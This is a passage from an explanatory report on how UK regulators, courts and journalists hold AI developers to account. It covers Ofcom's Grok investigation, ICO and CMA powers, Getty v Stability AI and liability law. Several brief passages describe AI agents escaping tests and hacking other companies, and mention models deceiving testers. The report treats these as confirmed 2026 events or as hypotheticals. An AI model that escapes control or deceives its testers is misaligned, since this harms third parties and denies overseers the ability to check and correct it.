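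Meta, X and TikTok challenged some of these demands in court and lost on 30 October 2026. The judges held that Ofcom decides what information it needs, and that a court will interfere with that decision only if it is irrational. The court decides for itself whether a demand is proportionate, but the companies had complained about cost only in general terms, without showing how much extra work the demands caused. The judges left open whether repeated demands could eventually become excessive.

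Ofcom finds it harder to enforce its decisions against companies with no business in Britain to protect. In October 2025 it fined 4chan, an American message board, £20,000 for failing to comply with information notices, plus £100 a day for up to 60 days. 4chan had already said it would not pay. In serious cases Ofcom can ask a court to make payment providers and advertisers withdraw from a service, or to make internet providers block it. Andrew Breeze, Ofcom's director for online safety technology policy, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights in February 2026 that these powers were "yet to be tested" (*Uncorrected oral evidence*, 2026).

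Anyone can complain to Ofcom about an online service. Ofcom does not rule on individual complaints, but uses them to decide which services to examine. Since the end of 2025, groups with expertise in online safety have also been able to make a "super-complaint". The group must be independent of the companies and represent users or the public. It must show that a feature of a service, or a company's conduct, creates a material risk of significant harm or seriously restricts free expression. The problem must normally involve more than one service, but a complaint about a single service qualifies if it is particularly important or affects a particularly large number of people.

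Ofcom must publish a response to an eligible super-complaint, normally within about four months, but it does not have to open an investigation. A children's charity could use the procedure to get a public answer about AI companions on several social networks, but not to make Ofcom examine whether a model can help someone build a weapon.

### The Information Commissioner and personal data

The ICO can intervene earlier, starting when a model is trained. William Malcolm, an ICO executive director, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that the regulator's remit covers the AI supply chain wherever a company processes personal data, from model training to phone apps. Developers train language models on large amounts of internet text, which inevitably includes information about real people, so data protection law usually applies to at least some of the training.

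The ICO can order a company to provide information, inspect how it handles data, and tell it to change or stop what it is doing. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 added powers to compel witnesses to answer questions and to require a technical report from an outside expert at the company's expense. Malcolm said that these reports would help the ICO see how developers build and test their models, for example to check for bias. The power to require them is probably the closest thing in British law to compulsory outside examination of an AI model, but the ICO can use it only to enforce data protection law.

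Some of that law is also hard to apply to AI. People can ask a company to delete their data, but Malcolm acknowledged that a developer may be unable to remove one person's details from a trained model. The regulator then has to decide whether filters that stop the model from revealing those details are enough.

Anyone who thinks a company has misused their data can complain to the ICO, which normally expects them to try the company first. A charity can complain for people who authorise it. The ICO must look into the complaint and report the outcome, but it doesn't have to decide whether the company broke the law. If it does nothing, a tribunal can order it to deal with the complaint but cannot tell it what to conclude.

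In practice the ICO relies heavily on persuasion. *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the ICO secured changes from ten AI developers in October 2026 after a call for evidence. When Meta launched Muse, a personal AI agent, in Britain the following month, it agreed to a voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme, according to the ICO's *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026). Malcolm told the committee that working with developers and engineers early was among the most effective things the ICO did. This is plausible, because a company can correct a fault more cheaply before a launch than after it, but working with developers early also makes it difficult for outsiders to tell how much the ICO asked for and how much it settled for.

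### The CMA, consumers and competition

The CMA can act if a company misleads consumers or imposes unfair terms on them. Since April 2025 it has been able to decide that a company has broken consumer law and fine it without first going to court. It can also investigate anti-competitive agreements and abuses of a dominant position. In those cases it can demand documents, question people and, usually with a warrant, search premises.

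The CMA's dealings with Meta in the autumn of 2026 involved both kinds of law. Before Meta launched Muse, the CMA persuaded it to make the agent's consumer terms fairer. According to LBC's *Regulators issue warnings after UK brands sign up to Meta's AI assistant*, the CMA's chief executive, Sarah Cardell, said, "We now need to examine carefully how Muse actually works in practice." In a joint letter to ministers on 16 November, the CMA, ICO, Ofcom and the Financial Conduct Authority had said they expected companies to meet the legal requirements for AI agents before launch, and to recheck compliance whenever they changed the product. Legal 500's *Meta's Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK* (2026) gives the example of a household budgeting assistant that later begins to recommend loans, and so may need authorisation as a credit broker.

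The other dispute was over the material Meta uses to develop AI. In October, Meta announced new terms that would have let it collect and reuse content from the websites of businesses with Facebook or Instagram accounts. The original wording included using the content to train its products. News publishers objected, but the CMA could not use its special digital markets powers because it had not designated Meta as having "strategic market status", meaning a powerful and entrenched position in a digital activity. Press Gazette's *UK competition watchdog 'very alive' to risks from sweeping Meta scraping change* reports that Cardell told peers the CMA could also use its ordinary competition powers.

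It then did so, after hearing from the News Media Association, a publishers' trade body, and the campaign group Movement for an Open Web. The CMA said Meta had delayed the new terms and then paused them before the CMA opened its investigation. The publishers therefore got a quick result with a complaint and the threat of a case. But they were a well-organised industry with an obvious commercial grievance, and a member of the public worried about a model's safety would find it much harder to show a breach of competition law.

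Approved consumer bodies such as Which? and Citizens Advice can also make super-complaints to the CMA about features of a market that significantly harm consumers. The CMA must publish a response within 90 days but, like Ofcom, can decide to take no further action.

### The Grok images

The most important test of these powers so far began at the turn of 2026. Users of X, Elon Musk's social network, found that they could post a photograph of a real person and ask xAI's chatbot, Grok, to undress the person in it. Grok replied publicly, so X also distributed the images. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, puts the number of child sexual abuse images generated and circulated at no fewer than 23,000.

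#### The reaction in January

Women told reporters that they felt "violated and humiliated", according to The Independent's *UK investigation launched into X over Grok AI's sexual images*. Ofcom contacted X on 5 January, and the ICO asked both companies for urgent information. X first limited image generation through the Grok account to paying subscribers, which Downing Street considered an insult to the victims. Keir Starmer, then Prime Minister, called the images "disgusting" and said banning X was an option, according to CyberScoop.

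Ofcom opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January. Within days, X said it had introduced measures to stop the Grok account from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing. CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?* records that Ofcom welcomed this but continued its investigation. X had made its most important change less than two weeks after Ofcom first contacted it, and long before anyone could have fined it.

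Ofcom was not solely responsible for this change, as X also faced worldwide press coverage, a threatened ban and complaints from other governments. The change was also incomplete. Reuters found that Grok still generated sexualised images even when users said that the people in them had not consented, according to *UK regulator reviews X's compliance as Grok faces new restrictions* (2026).

#### Two regulators, two investigations

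Ofcom is examining whether X, as a social network, properly assessed the risk of illegal images, took reasonable measures to prevent them and removed them quickly enough. Ofcom could not investigate xAI for creating illegal images through Grok's separate app and website. The Online Safety Act covers such an image only if it is pornographic, comes from an internet search or can be seen by other users. Ofcom did consider whether xAI had adequate age checks to keep children away from pornography.

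The ICO had fewer difficulties. On 3 February it opened investigations into both X and xAI, because making a sexual image of a real person from a photograph uses that person's data. It said it would look at whether the companies had built safeguards into Grok's design and deployment. Data protection law thus let the ICO examine the developer's choices about a model, while online safety law mainly let Ofcom examine the platform where people saw the results. The Information Commissioner resigned that summer after a workplace investigation (Muncaster, 2026, *Information Commissioner Resigns After Workplace Investigation*).

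Ofcom first gathers evidence, and the company must comply with its demands for it. If Ofcom has reasonable grounds to think that the company broke the law, it issues a provisional decision, and the company can reply before Ofcom makes a final one. This procedure protects the company from an unfair penalty and makes a fine more likely to survive an appeal. It also means that an investigation can last much longer than the scandal that caused it.

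#### What changed, and where the cases stand

By October 2026 Ofcom had also found that, in some circumstances, accounts that had not proved their owner's age could see pornography that X had placed behind age checks. X fixed the fault, and Ofcom stopped examining X's duties to protect children so that it could concentrate on illegal content. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) says that it made no finding on those duties and might return to them. The decision probably saved time, but X obtained it by fixing the fault after Ofcom had discovered it.

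Ofcom also obtained changes from xAI, now called SpaceXAI, to the separate Grok service, which Ofcom could not fully investigate. At the start of the year, the company restricted images of real people in revealing clothes. It later stopped people with British internet addresses from making or viewing pornography with Grok's image tools, and prevented its "companion" chatbots from having sexually explicit conversations with British users. Ofcom says these restrictions followed its engagement with the company. They show that a regulator can get results beyond its legal powers when a company wants to avoid further trouble. But SpaceXAI could presumably reverse the restriction on revealing images without breaching the Online Safety Act, since Ofcom had said the Act did not cover most such images.

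Parliament and ministers changed the law before the regulators finished their cases. Since 6 February 2026 it has been a crime to create an intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one. Sharing such images was already illegal. According to the Society for Computers and Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up*, Ofcom responded to the Crime and Policing Act 2026 by proposing that platforms remove reported intimate images within 48 hours, and is consulting on the proposal until 20 January 2027. The Act also makes it an offence to make or supply an AI tool designed to produce child sexual abuse images. The developer of a general-purpose model would not normally commit that offence if users misused the model.

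The law on chatbots has taken longer to settle. In October, Ofcom was still discussing with SpaceXAI how the Online Safety Act applied to the separate Grok service.

In early December both British investigations were still open. Ofcom had not announced even a provisional decision against X after eleven months, and the ICO had announced no outcome. The European Commission's investigation of X, opened on 26 January, was also unfinished. No company has yet had to pay a penalty in Britain for the Grok images. The case is good evidence that British regulators can help to get a harmful feature changed, but it does not yet show that they can punish a large AI company for releasing one.

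### Companies with no British office: Clearview AI

xAI is American, and the X company under investigation is based in Ireland. British data law applies to a company without a British office in two situations: when it offers goods or services to people in the United Kingdom, or when it monitors their behaviour there. A chatbot on sale to British customers clearly meets the first test. The litigation over Clearview AI, a facial recognition company based in New York, has clarified the second.

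Clearview copied billions of photographs from websites and social networks and converted the faces into numerical codes. A police officer could upload a picture of an unknown person and receive matching photographs, with links to the pages they came from. British police forces had tried the service, but Clearview had no customers in Britain by May 2022, when the ICO fined it about £7.5 million and ordered it to delete British residents' data.

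Clearview appealed, and in October 2023 the First-tier Tribunal ruled that the ICO had no jurisdiction. The tribunal accepted that Clearview's work was related to its customers' monitoring of people in Britain. But the customers were foreign police and security agencies, and the tribunal held that their activities, and therefore Clearview's work for them, were outside the scope of the law.

The Upper Tribunal reversed that decision in October 2025. It held that a private company could not escape British data law simply because its customers were foreign governments. It also interpreted "monitoring" broadly, to include automatically collecting and sorting information about people for possible later use, even if no one is watching them at the time. It then sent the case back to the lower tribunal to decide the rest of Clearview's appeal.

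The ruling helps the ICO with foreign companies that build databases of identifiable people. It is less clear whether the ruling would help with a company that trains a language model on British web pages and never sells it in Britain. The company could argue that it is not monitoring behaviour, because it trains the model to predict text, not to track anyone. Most leading developers have offices or customers in Britain and cannot rely on that argument for their main products. Even so, the ICO took more than three years just to establish that it could act against Clearview, and it could struggle to collect a fine from a company with no British assets.

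### Why training, internal use and loss of control fall outside

Suppose a developer trains a model that can help design a dangerous virus, and uses it only inside the company. Ofcom would have no online service to regulate, and the CMA would have no misled consumers to protect. The ICO could ask whether the training data included personal information, but not whether the model could help design a virus. If the company then released the model as a chatbot, more laws would apply, but none of the three regulators could stop the release on the grounds that the model might help someone start an epidemic.

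A model that escapes human control would cause similar problems. When an AI agent breaks out of a test and hacks another company, the police can investigate a possible computer crime, and the ICO can become involved if the agent obtained personal data. Neither has a duty to check beforehand whether the developer's test environment is secure.

These gaps exist because Parliament wrote the relevant laws to address particular harms. The Online Safety Act covers illegal content and content harmful to children. Breeze told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that Parliament had chosen not to give Ofcom power over material that was lawful but harmful to adults, including most misinformation. Other laws leave out most developers. The Human Rights Act applies to public authorities, and the Equality Act may not reach a developer that sells only to other businesses. Strict liability for defective products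 covers AI only when it is part of a physical product, according to Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like*.

There is a reasonable case for regulating AI by its uses. If AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, its risks differ between a hospital and a factory, and regulators who already know each field may be best placed to control them. Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour member of the committee, compared AI to medicines, which a regulator must approve before anyone sells them. Breeze mentioned both comparisons without choosing between them and called the question "a very live debate". The medicines comparison seems better for the most severe risks, because a company may create them before it has any customers, while the electricity comparison works better for problems such as a biased recruitment tool or an unfair subscription.

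### Resources or powers

In February, the Conservative MP Sir Desmond Swayne asked the regulators whether they needed more money, technical expertise or legal powers. Computer Weekly later reported that several regulators had identified a lack of resources, rather than powers, as the greatest obstacle. The transcript supports this mainly for the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC). Its chair, Mary-Ann Stephenson, said its budget had been frozen at £17.1 million since 2012, leaving it about 35% worse off over ten years. Asked about biased AI systems, she said the problem was less about powers than capacity. The EHRC had helped an Uber Eats driver bring a case after facial recognition software failed to recognise him, and she said he could not have afforded it alone.

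The other two regulators, Ofcom and the ICO, gave a different answer. Breeze said that Ofcom's biggest challenge was how quickly AI products change, and that it had the resources to meet it, including about 60 specialists in AI and machine learning. Malcolm said that the ICO could always do more with more money, but that it worked within its budget and had enough power to intervene. The ICO also told the committee that the data protection problems AI creates were not "insurmountable under the current legislation", according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*.

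The committee nonetheless concluded in September that regulators lacked the powers they needed before a product was released, and it recommended a new AI regulator. The regulators' own evidence supported much of this. When Chakrabarti asked whether any of them could approve or refuse a new AI product in advance, Stephenson said the EHRC could not and Malcolm said the ICO had "no veto as such". Breeze later said that Ofcom had no powers over the earlier stages of AI development, which was why it valued its work with AISI.

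The two sides disagree partly because they had different harms in mind. Juliet Campbell, an MP on the committee, had asked whether existing powers were enough to stop AI from harming human rights and equality. Malcolm said that the ICO's were, but his answer concerned accountability, transparency and data protection. The committee's conclusion also covered harms that no existing regulator is responsible for. More money would let the EHRC support more people like the Uber Eats driver, and might help the ICO finish its cases sooner, but it would not let any regulator examine an unreleased model for dangerous capabilities. Regulators also lack powers over some existing harms. The day before the hearing, Ofcom had announced that the law prevented it from investigating most of the images made with the separate Grok service.

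### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill is the government's main measure before Parliament to counter AI-assisted hacking. It would update 2018 rules that require essential services, such as energy, transport, water and health, to protect their computer systems. It would also extend these rules to larger data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT. Organisations would have 24 hours to alert the regulator and the National Cyber Security Centre to a serious incident, and 72 hours to submit a fuller report. The most serious breaches could lead to a fine of £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

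Under the bill, Ofcom would regulate data centres, and the ICO would regulate companies that manage IT systems, as it already regulates cloud services and online marketplaces. The operator of a data centre in Britain that trains AI models could therefore have to prove that the centre was secure against attack, but not that the models were safe.

The bill could reach some AI developers more directly because it would let regulators designate "critical suppliers", companies whose failure could seriously disrupt an essential service. If hospitals came to depend on one company's AI system, a regulator might designate that company and require it to secure the system and report attacks on it. These duties would help if criminals broke into the system, but they would not oblige the developer to report that its model had deceived testers or that staff had found it could attack other networks.

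The bill would also let ministers bring further activities under the rules by regulation, without another Act. Andy Burnham may have meant this when he told MPs that the bill offered ways to add requirements. But the power is meant to protect the networks and information systems that essential services rely on, so ministers could not easily use it to impose general safety tests on frontier models.

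## Court cases against AI developers and the government

Anyone with a legal claim can sue an AI developer without waiting for a regulator to act, and a judge can order the developer to pay damages or change its conduct. But very few claims over AI have reached the British courts. The best known is Getty Images v Stability AI, which the developer won on almost every point in November 2025. The judge did not rule on whether a company may train a model on copyrighted work without permission.

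### What a court adds, and what a claimant must show

In a civil case each side must give the other its relevant documents, including those that damage its own case. Lawyers can then question the company's staff in front of a judge, who decides the dispute in a public judgment that both sides must obey. MPs rarely obtain anything comparable on their own. In 2018 a Commons committee published Facebook emails that had left the company only because Facebook had to disclose them in Six4Three's lawsuit in California.

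A claimant must identify a legal wrong. Releasing a dangerous model is not in itself unlawful, so the claim has to fit an existing category such as copyright infringement, negligence or misuse of personal data. The claimant must also link the wrong to Britain and prove that it caused the loss. Money is another obstacle, because a claimant who loses normally has to pay most of the other side's legal costs. A claimant who wins against a company with no British assets may need an American court to enforce the judgment.

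A court can sometimes forbid an act before it causes harm. To stop the release of a model, a claimant would have to show that serious harm to them was imminent and highly likely. The company would hold most of the evidence, and the claimant would need it before the company had to disclose it.

### Getty Images v Stability AI

Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI in London in 2023. Stability is a British company whose model, Stable Diffusion, turns written descriptions into pictures. The company trained it on millions of images from the internet, including Getty's.

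Getty said that Stability had copied its photographs to train the model, and that some of the model's pictures were also copies. It also argued that the model was an illegal copy that Stability had brought into Britain, and that imitations of Getty's watermarks in the pictures infringed its trade marks.

#### The claim about training

Stability did not deny copying Getty's images, but said it had not done so in Britain. Mondaq's *Getty Images vs. Stability AI* explains that British copyright law covers only copying that takes place in Britain. Getty asked the court to infer that some of the copying had happened there, because Stability was a British company with developers in the country. According to Bird & Bird, Stability's solicitors, Stability tried in 2023 to have this claim dismissed before trial, but failed. However, Getty did not set out a detailed case on where the training took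 place until seven weeks before the trial, and the judge, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith, agreed with Stability that this was very late.

Compulsory disclosure helped Getty less than it might have hoped, partly because Stability had kept limited records. In its hurry to get to trial, Getty did not follow up the gaps properly, so it could not ask the judge to hold them against Stability. At the trial in June 2025, Stability's witnesses said that all the training had run on foreign cloud servers and that nobody had needed to download the training data to Britain. Getty then dropped the claim. The University of London's *AI, Copyright and the Limits of UK Law* (2026) notes that the claim failed because of where the computers were, even though Stability had developers in Britain.

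Getty also dropped its claim about the pictures the model produced, saying that Stability had agreed to block the prompts Getty had complained of. In December the judge dismissed the abandoned copyright claims, which Getty had pursued "at vast expense". She required the order to state that Getty had abandoned them, so that nobody could later suggest she had ruled on them. Her ruling, the High Court's *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025), notes that Stability had by then retired every version of the model in dispute.

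#### Whether a model is an infringing copy

Getty's remaining copyright claim did not depend on where the training took place. A company may not import or distribute an "infringing copy" in Britain, and an article made abroad can count as one if making it in Britain would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that Stable Diffusion was such an article, according to Adde's *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2026).

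The High Court gave its main judgment in *Getty Images -v- Stability AI* (2025) on 4 November 2025. Smith accepted that something intangible, such as software, can be an article. But she held that Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy, because its weights, the numbers a model acquires in training, do not store any of Getty's pictures. Using infringing copies to make the model did not make it an infringing copy, since it "has never consisted of or contained a copy", as Sidley's *The UK's First Copyright vs. AI Decision* quotes her. Getty won only on trade marks, and Popple and Acton (2026) describe that finding as limited and historic.

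Smith let Getty appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy". No court had yet considered the question for an AI model, and she thought reasonable lawyers could disagree. According to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*, the Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in November 2026. The appeal was still open later that month.

If Getty wins, companies that let people in Britain download models trained abroad could face similar claims. The effect on services like ChatGPT would probably be smaller, because their users never receive a copy of the model. Whether Getty wins or loses, the case would not settle whether a company can legally train a model on copyrighted work in Britain. Kanishka Narayan's claim that copyright law already forbids this for frontier language models therefore remains untested.

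Some British rights holders have taken or threatened legal action abroad instead. Axel Scheffler, who lives in Britain and illustrated *The Gruffalo*, has threatened to sue AI companies in Germany over generated images of the character, according to Legal 500's *The Gruffalo Goes To Court* (2026). In December PRS for Music, which represents songwriters and composers, joined a Danish case against Suno, an American AI music company. Music Week's *PRS For Music joins Koda in Danish legal action against Suno* reports that a German music rights organisation had already won a first ruling against Suno in Munich in July.

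Getty said it had spent "millions of pounds" on its case against a single developer, according to Not Ltd's *AI firm Stability AI wins High Court case against Getty Images*. Few other claimants could afford to lose such a case. Getty asked governments for stronger transparency rules, which peers had tried and failed to secure a few months earlier. It still planned to use the judge's findings of fact in its separate American case against Stability, according to Pinsent Masons.

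### Claims on behalf of large groups

When a company misuses people's data, each person rarely loses enough to justify a lawsuit. Richard Lloyd, a former director of the consumer group Which?, tried to solve this problem by suing Google on behalf of more than four million iPhone users. He alleged that Google had secretly tracked their browsing in 2011 and 2012 to sell advertising. He used a representative action, in which one person sues for everyone with the same interest without first asking them to join. He suggested damages of £750 each, or about £3 billion in total.

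The Supreme Court unanimously stopped the claim in *Lloyd v Google* in November 2021. It held that the Data Protection Act 1998 allowed compensation for material damage or distress, but not for losing control of data alone. Lloyd therefore needed evidence of how Google had used each person's data and how that had affected them, which he could not provide for four million people. The court said that a representative could instead seek a ruling that a company had broken the law, after which people could claim damages individually. But that ruling would bring in no money, so investors who fund lawsuits in return for a share of the damages have little reason to pay for it. Newer data protection law has replaced the 1998 Act, but proving each person's loss is still difficult.

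Google DeepMind has already benefited from similar reasoning. Andrew Prismall sued Google and DeepMind on behalf of about 1.6 million people whose medical records a London NHS trust had passed to DeepMind, which was developing an app to detect kidney injury. He relied on the law against misuse of private information, hoping to avoid the problem that had defeated Lloyd's claim. The Court of Appeal rejected his claim in December 2024 because a claim for the whole group had to succeed even for the patients who had lost the least privacy, and their cases were too weak.

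Large groups have a better chance in the Competition Appeal Tribunal. Since 2015 the tribunal has been able to let one representative sue on behalf of everyone affected who does not opt out, and to award a total sum without working out each person's loss. In October 2025 it found that Apple had overcharged App Store customers, and Apple faced damages of up to about £1.5 billion.

The claimant must show a breach of competition law, such as the abuse of a dominant position, and lawyers can sometimes present a complaint about data as such a breach. In 2024 the tribunal allowed a claim on behalf of about 45 million Facebook users to proceed. It alleges that Meta abused its dominance by demanding their data as a condition of using the site. People who pay for a chatbot could perhaps sue over unfair prices in the same way, but the tribunal could not hear a claim that a model was dangerous.

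### Judicial review and the Iver data centre

Judicial review is a court challenge to a public body's decision. The judge asks whether the body acted lawfully, rationally and fairly, not whether it decided wisely. If the challenge succeeds, the judge can quash the decision, but the body can often reach the same result again lawfully. A private company's decision to release a model is not open to judicial review.

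Campaigners have had more success challenging the data centres that AI needs. In 2025 ministers overruled the local council and approved a 90-megawatt data centre at Iver in Buckinghamshire. Foxglove, a non-profit that campaigns on technology, and the environmental charity Global Action Plan challenged the approval in the High Court. They argued that ministers had not considered how the site's electricity demand would affect the climate, according to Reuters' *UK court gives go-ahead to challenge to large data centre* (2026).

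Foxglove and Global Action Plan's online appeal, *Stop the Government forcing through Destructive Data Centres* (2025), raised £26,381 from 1,119 pledges. That would have paid for very little of Getty's case. Judicial reviews usually cost less because courts decide them mainly on documents and legal argument, and the rules for environmental cases normally cap what a losing charity must pay the other side at £10,000.

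In January 2026, shortly before the first hearing, the government admitted a "serious logical error" and accepted that the court should quash the approval, as Leigh Day's *Government admits to "serious error" as permission granted for legal case* (2026) reports. Its lawyers conceded that ministers had not ensured that the developer, Greystoke, would keep its promises to limit damage to the climate, according to Global Action Plan (2026). Greystoke continued to defend the approval, so the court allowed the case to go ahead. In April the company accepted that it would have to make those promises binding through a contract with the council, Foxglove (2026) reports.

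The campaigners turned a company's voluntary promise into an enforceable one. Nobody in Britain has yet done this with an AI developer's promises about the safety of its models. The campaigners did not change the government's policy of encouraging data centres, and the law firm Gowling WLG called the concession "a procedural capitulation, not a policy U‑turn".

This kind of legal challenge is difficult to bring over frontier models. Planning law requires ministers to make a formal decision about a large building, and campaigners can challenge that decision if ministers don't follow the required steps. No minister approves a model, so campaigners have no equivalent decision to challenge. A judge also would not order the government to introduce the AI bill that Labour promised, because the courts leave the introduction of bills to ministers and Parliament.

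### Who would be liable for serious harm

If a frontier model harmed someone in Britain, the companies involved would usually divide the cost according to their contracts. The injured person would often have no contract with any of them and would have to sue for negligence, which means showing that the defendant owed them a duty of care, did not take reasonable care, and caused harm that it could have foreseen.

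The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group chaired by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published a statement in July 2026 on how English law applies to harm from AI. The statement, drafted by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, does not bind judges, but courts have often cited the group's earlier work. It concludes that existing law can deal with most of these harms without special legislation. How well that law would protect someone harmed by a frontier model depends on how the harm happened.

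If an NHS hospital used an AI tool that missed a patient's cancer, the trust could not escape liability by blaming the company that made the tool, as Shoosmiths explain. The patient would therefore have a British defendant able to pay damages. The trust's contract with the developer would determine whether it could recover any of that money.

If a criminal used a model to attack a water company, the developer would probably not be liable. The criminal's independent decision normally breaks the legal link between the developer's conduct and the harm, according to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?*. Whittaker's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* describes an exception for AI that is obviously dangerous. A claimant could use published test results to show that the developer knew what its model could do, so AISI's evaluations might matter in court even though they are not legally binding.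 This also gives a cautious developer a reason to keep its own test results private. But avoiding tests altogether would not be a safe defence, because the court can ask what a reasonable company would have foreseen.

The developer would be in a weaker position if an agent escaped from a test and attacked the water company on its own. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* reports the Taskforce's view that a developer is more likely to be liable the more a system can do without human input. After the escapes that several developers confirmed in September 2026, a company would struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen another. Even so, negligence law gives little help to businesses that lose money without injury or damage to property, and a cyberattack may cause mostly that kind of loss.

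Proving the cause would be difficult in many of these cases. A claimant normally has to show that the harm would not have happened "but for" the defendant's conduct. If criminals designed a virus with a model's help, someone it infected might have to prove that the criminals could not have designed it without the model. The courts have relaxed this rule before, notably for workers who developed cancer after several employers had exposed them to asbestos, and the Taskforce says they could do so for AI.

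The Association of Personal Injury Lawyers (APIL) was less confident when it responded to a draft of the statement. It worried that injured people could go without compensation if a court held that an AI system's own learning had broken the chain of causation. If nobody was at fault, the victim generally bears the loss. Damages are also a poor remedy for a catastrophe, because the losses could exceed everything the developer owns.

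### Whether software is a product

Under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, the maker of a defective product is liable for death, injury and damage to private property, even if it took reasonable care. The claimant still has to show that the product was less safe than people are entitled to expect, and that the defect caused the harm.

The Act defines a product as goods or electricity and does not mention software, so the Taskforce thinks it probably covers AI only inside a physical product. The maker of a faulty model could therefore be strictly liable if the model is in a robot but not if it is in a phone app. Parliament passed the Act when most software came on a disk, and the courts have not settled whether it covers software that people download or use over the internet.

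In December 2025 the Law Commission's *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025) described the Act as "no longer fit for purpose". In October 2026 the commission, an independent body that reviews the law, provisionally proposed treating software and AI systems as products however a company supplies them. According to the Law Commission's *Product liability*, it is also considering a presumption that a product was defective when the evidence is exceptionally difficult. The consultation closes on 14 January 2027, and the commission expects to send its final recommendations to Parliament late that year.

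Even if Parliament accepts the proposals, developers will probably have a defence. Under the present Act, a producer can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time. The Law Commission wants to keep the existing defences and update them for digital products. A developer might well use this defence, since even its own researchers cannot fully explain why a frontier model behaves as it does. A claimant could reply that the developer knew its models were unpredictable and sold them anyway.

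## Journalism, leaks and freedom of information

Reporters can question an AI developer without bringing a legal claim, and they often find the facts that MPs later use. They cannot force a company to disclose anything, whereas a claimant who sues can eventually force it to hand over documents. The public learned from the Financial Times that AISI had not tested Claude Mythos 5.1. Neither Anthropic nor the government had announced this.

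### Records that anyone can read

A reporter can begin with the accounts that British subsidiaries of American developers must file every year at Companies House, the public register of companies, where anyone can read them for free. A large subsidiary's accounts show its revenue, staff numbers and total wage bill, but not which models it is training or what its tests have found. Regulators' decisions sometimes add other figures. When the CMA looked at Amazon's partnership with Anthropic in 2024, it found that Anthropic's British turnover was no more than £70 million.

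Developers usually publish a "model card" with a new model, describing what it can do and how they tested it. In April 2025 Fortune (2025) reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without one, despite its promises to governments. The magazine also asked whether AISI had tested the model, and Google's spokesperson did not answer. In late August, after British parliamentarians complained in an open letter, Google DeepMind told Fortune that its models went through safety checks "including by U.K. AISI", but did not say when AISI had received Gemini 2.5 Pro. More than four months after Fortune first asked, the company told Time magazine that it had shared the model with AISI, though not before the release.

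Government departments publish quarterly lists of ministers' meetings with outside organisations. The list from DSIT (2026) for October to December 2025 gives the minister, the date, the organisation and a few words on the purpose. It gives the purpose of Liz Kendall's 21 October meeting with CoreWeave, which runs data centres for AI companies, as "To discuss AI infrastructure". A reporter can learn from an entry like this whom to ask about, but not what the company wanted or what the minister said.

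The lists are more useful for counting meetings. UKTN (2025) found that senior DSIT officials met Google at least eight times in the last quarter of 2024, more than any other company. They also met Anthropic that December to discuss AI agents in public services, two months before the company signed its agreement with the government.

Documents released under freedom of information law gave some details of meetings between AI developers and Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary. According to Tech.eu's *Anthropic met UK tech secretary every month in Q1* (2025), he met Anthropic's policy chief, Jack Clark, in January and March 2025, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 10 February. They discussed energy, the Paris AI summit and the international AI landscape, and at one meeting Kyle explained why he was renaming AISI. On the day he met Amodei, Kyle also met Sam Altman of OpenAI and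 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and asked Hassabis for a further conversation about AI that could match humans at any task. The documents were redacted, so they reveal more about the subjects discussed than about any requests the companies made.

The lobbying register is much less useful. A 2014 Act requires consultants who are paid to lobby ministers or the most senior civil servants to register and name their clients. A company's own staff do not have to register. The policy executives whom OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta sent to the Business Committee in October 2026 could lobby a minister for their employers every week without appearing on the register. Scotland's register includes in-house lobbyists but covers only face-to-face lobbying of politicians and senior officials in Scotland.

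### The government's agreements with three developers

Ministers have signed and published memorandums of understanding with Anthropic (February 2025), OpenAI (July 2025) and Google DeepMind (December 2025). Anthropic's is mainly about using its Claude models in public services. OpenAI's also covers data centres and other investment in Britain, and Google DeepMind's covers scientific research and education. All three companies also agreed to work with AISI.

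The memorandums are statements of intent that neither side can enforce. They do not oblige a company to give AISI a model before release, or to wait for the test results if it does. They do not set prices for services the government might later buy, and contain few targets that would let an outsider judge whether an agreement had succeeded.

Reporters have to ask what has come of the government's agreements with AI developers. In March 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that Anthropic was developing an assistant for the government's website and that OpenAI was working with the Ministry of Justice, according to Westminster Brief. Five days later UKTN's *No OpenAI trials have taken place since signing of UK MoU* (2026) reported that DSIT had run no trials under the OpenAI agreement in more than seven months. DSIT disclosed this in response to a freedom of information request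 from Valliance, an AI consultancy with a commercial interest in arguing that the government was moving too slowly. Both statements can be true, because DSIT was answering only for itself.

### Making a freedom of information request about AISI

Under the Freedom of Information Act 2000, anyone can ask a public body for information it holds, without giving a reason. The Act does not apply to private companies, so a reporter can ask only for what a developer has given the government or what officials have written about the developer. Parliament also exempted ARIA, a research funding agency, from the Act when it created the agency.

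Requests about AISI now go to the Cabinet Office, which took over the institute from DSIT in July 2026 under the government's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026).

A reporter would do best to ask for something narrow, such as the summary of a particular evaluation that AISI sent to ministers. A department can refuse a request if finding the information would cost more than £600, which the rules treat as 24 hours of work. It can also refuse a vexatious request, which includes one that would impose an unreasonable burden. Otherwise it must reply within 20 working days, though it can take longer to weigh the public interest. Departments sometimes miss the deadline. In its February decision *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2026), the ICO, which enforces freedom of information law, gave DSIT 30 days to answer an overdue request.

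The department then considers whether any of the Act's exemptions apply. The most likely ones for a request about AISI are these:

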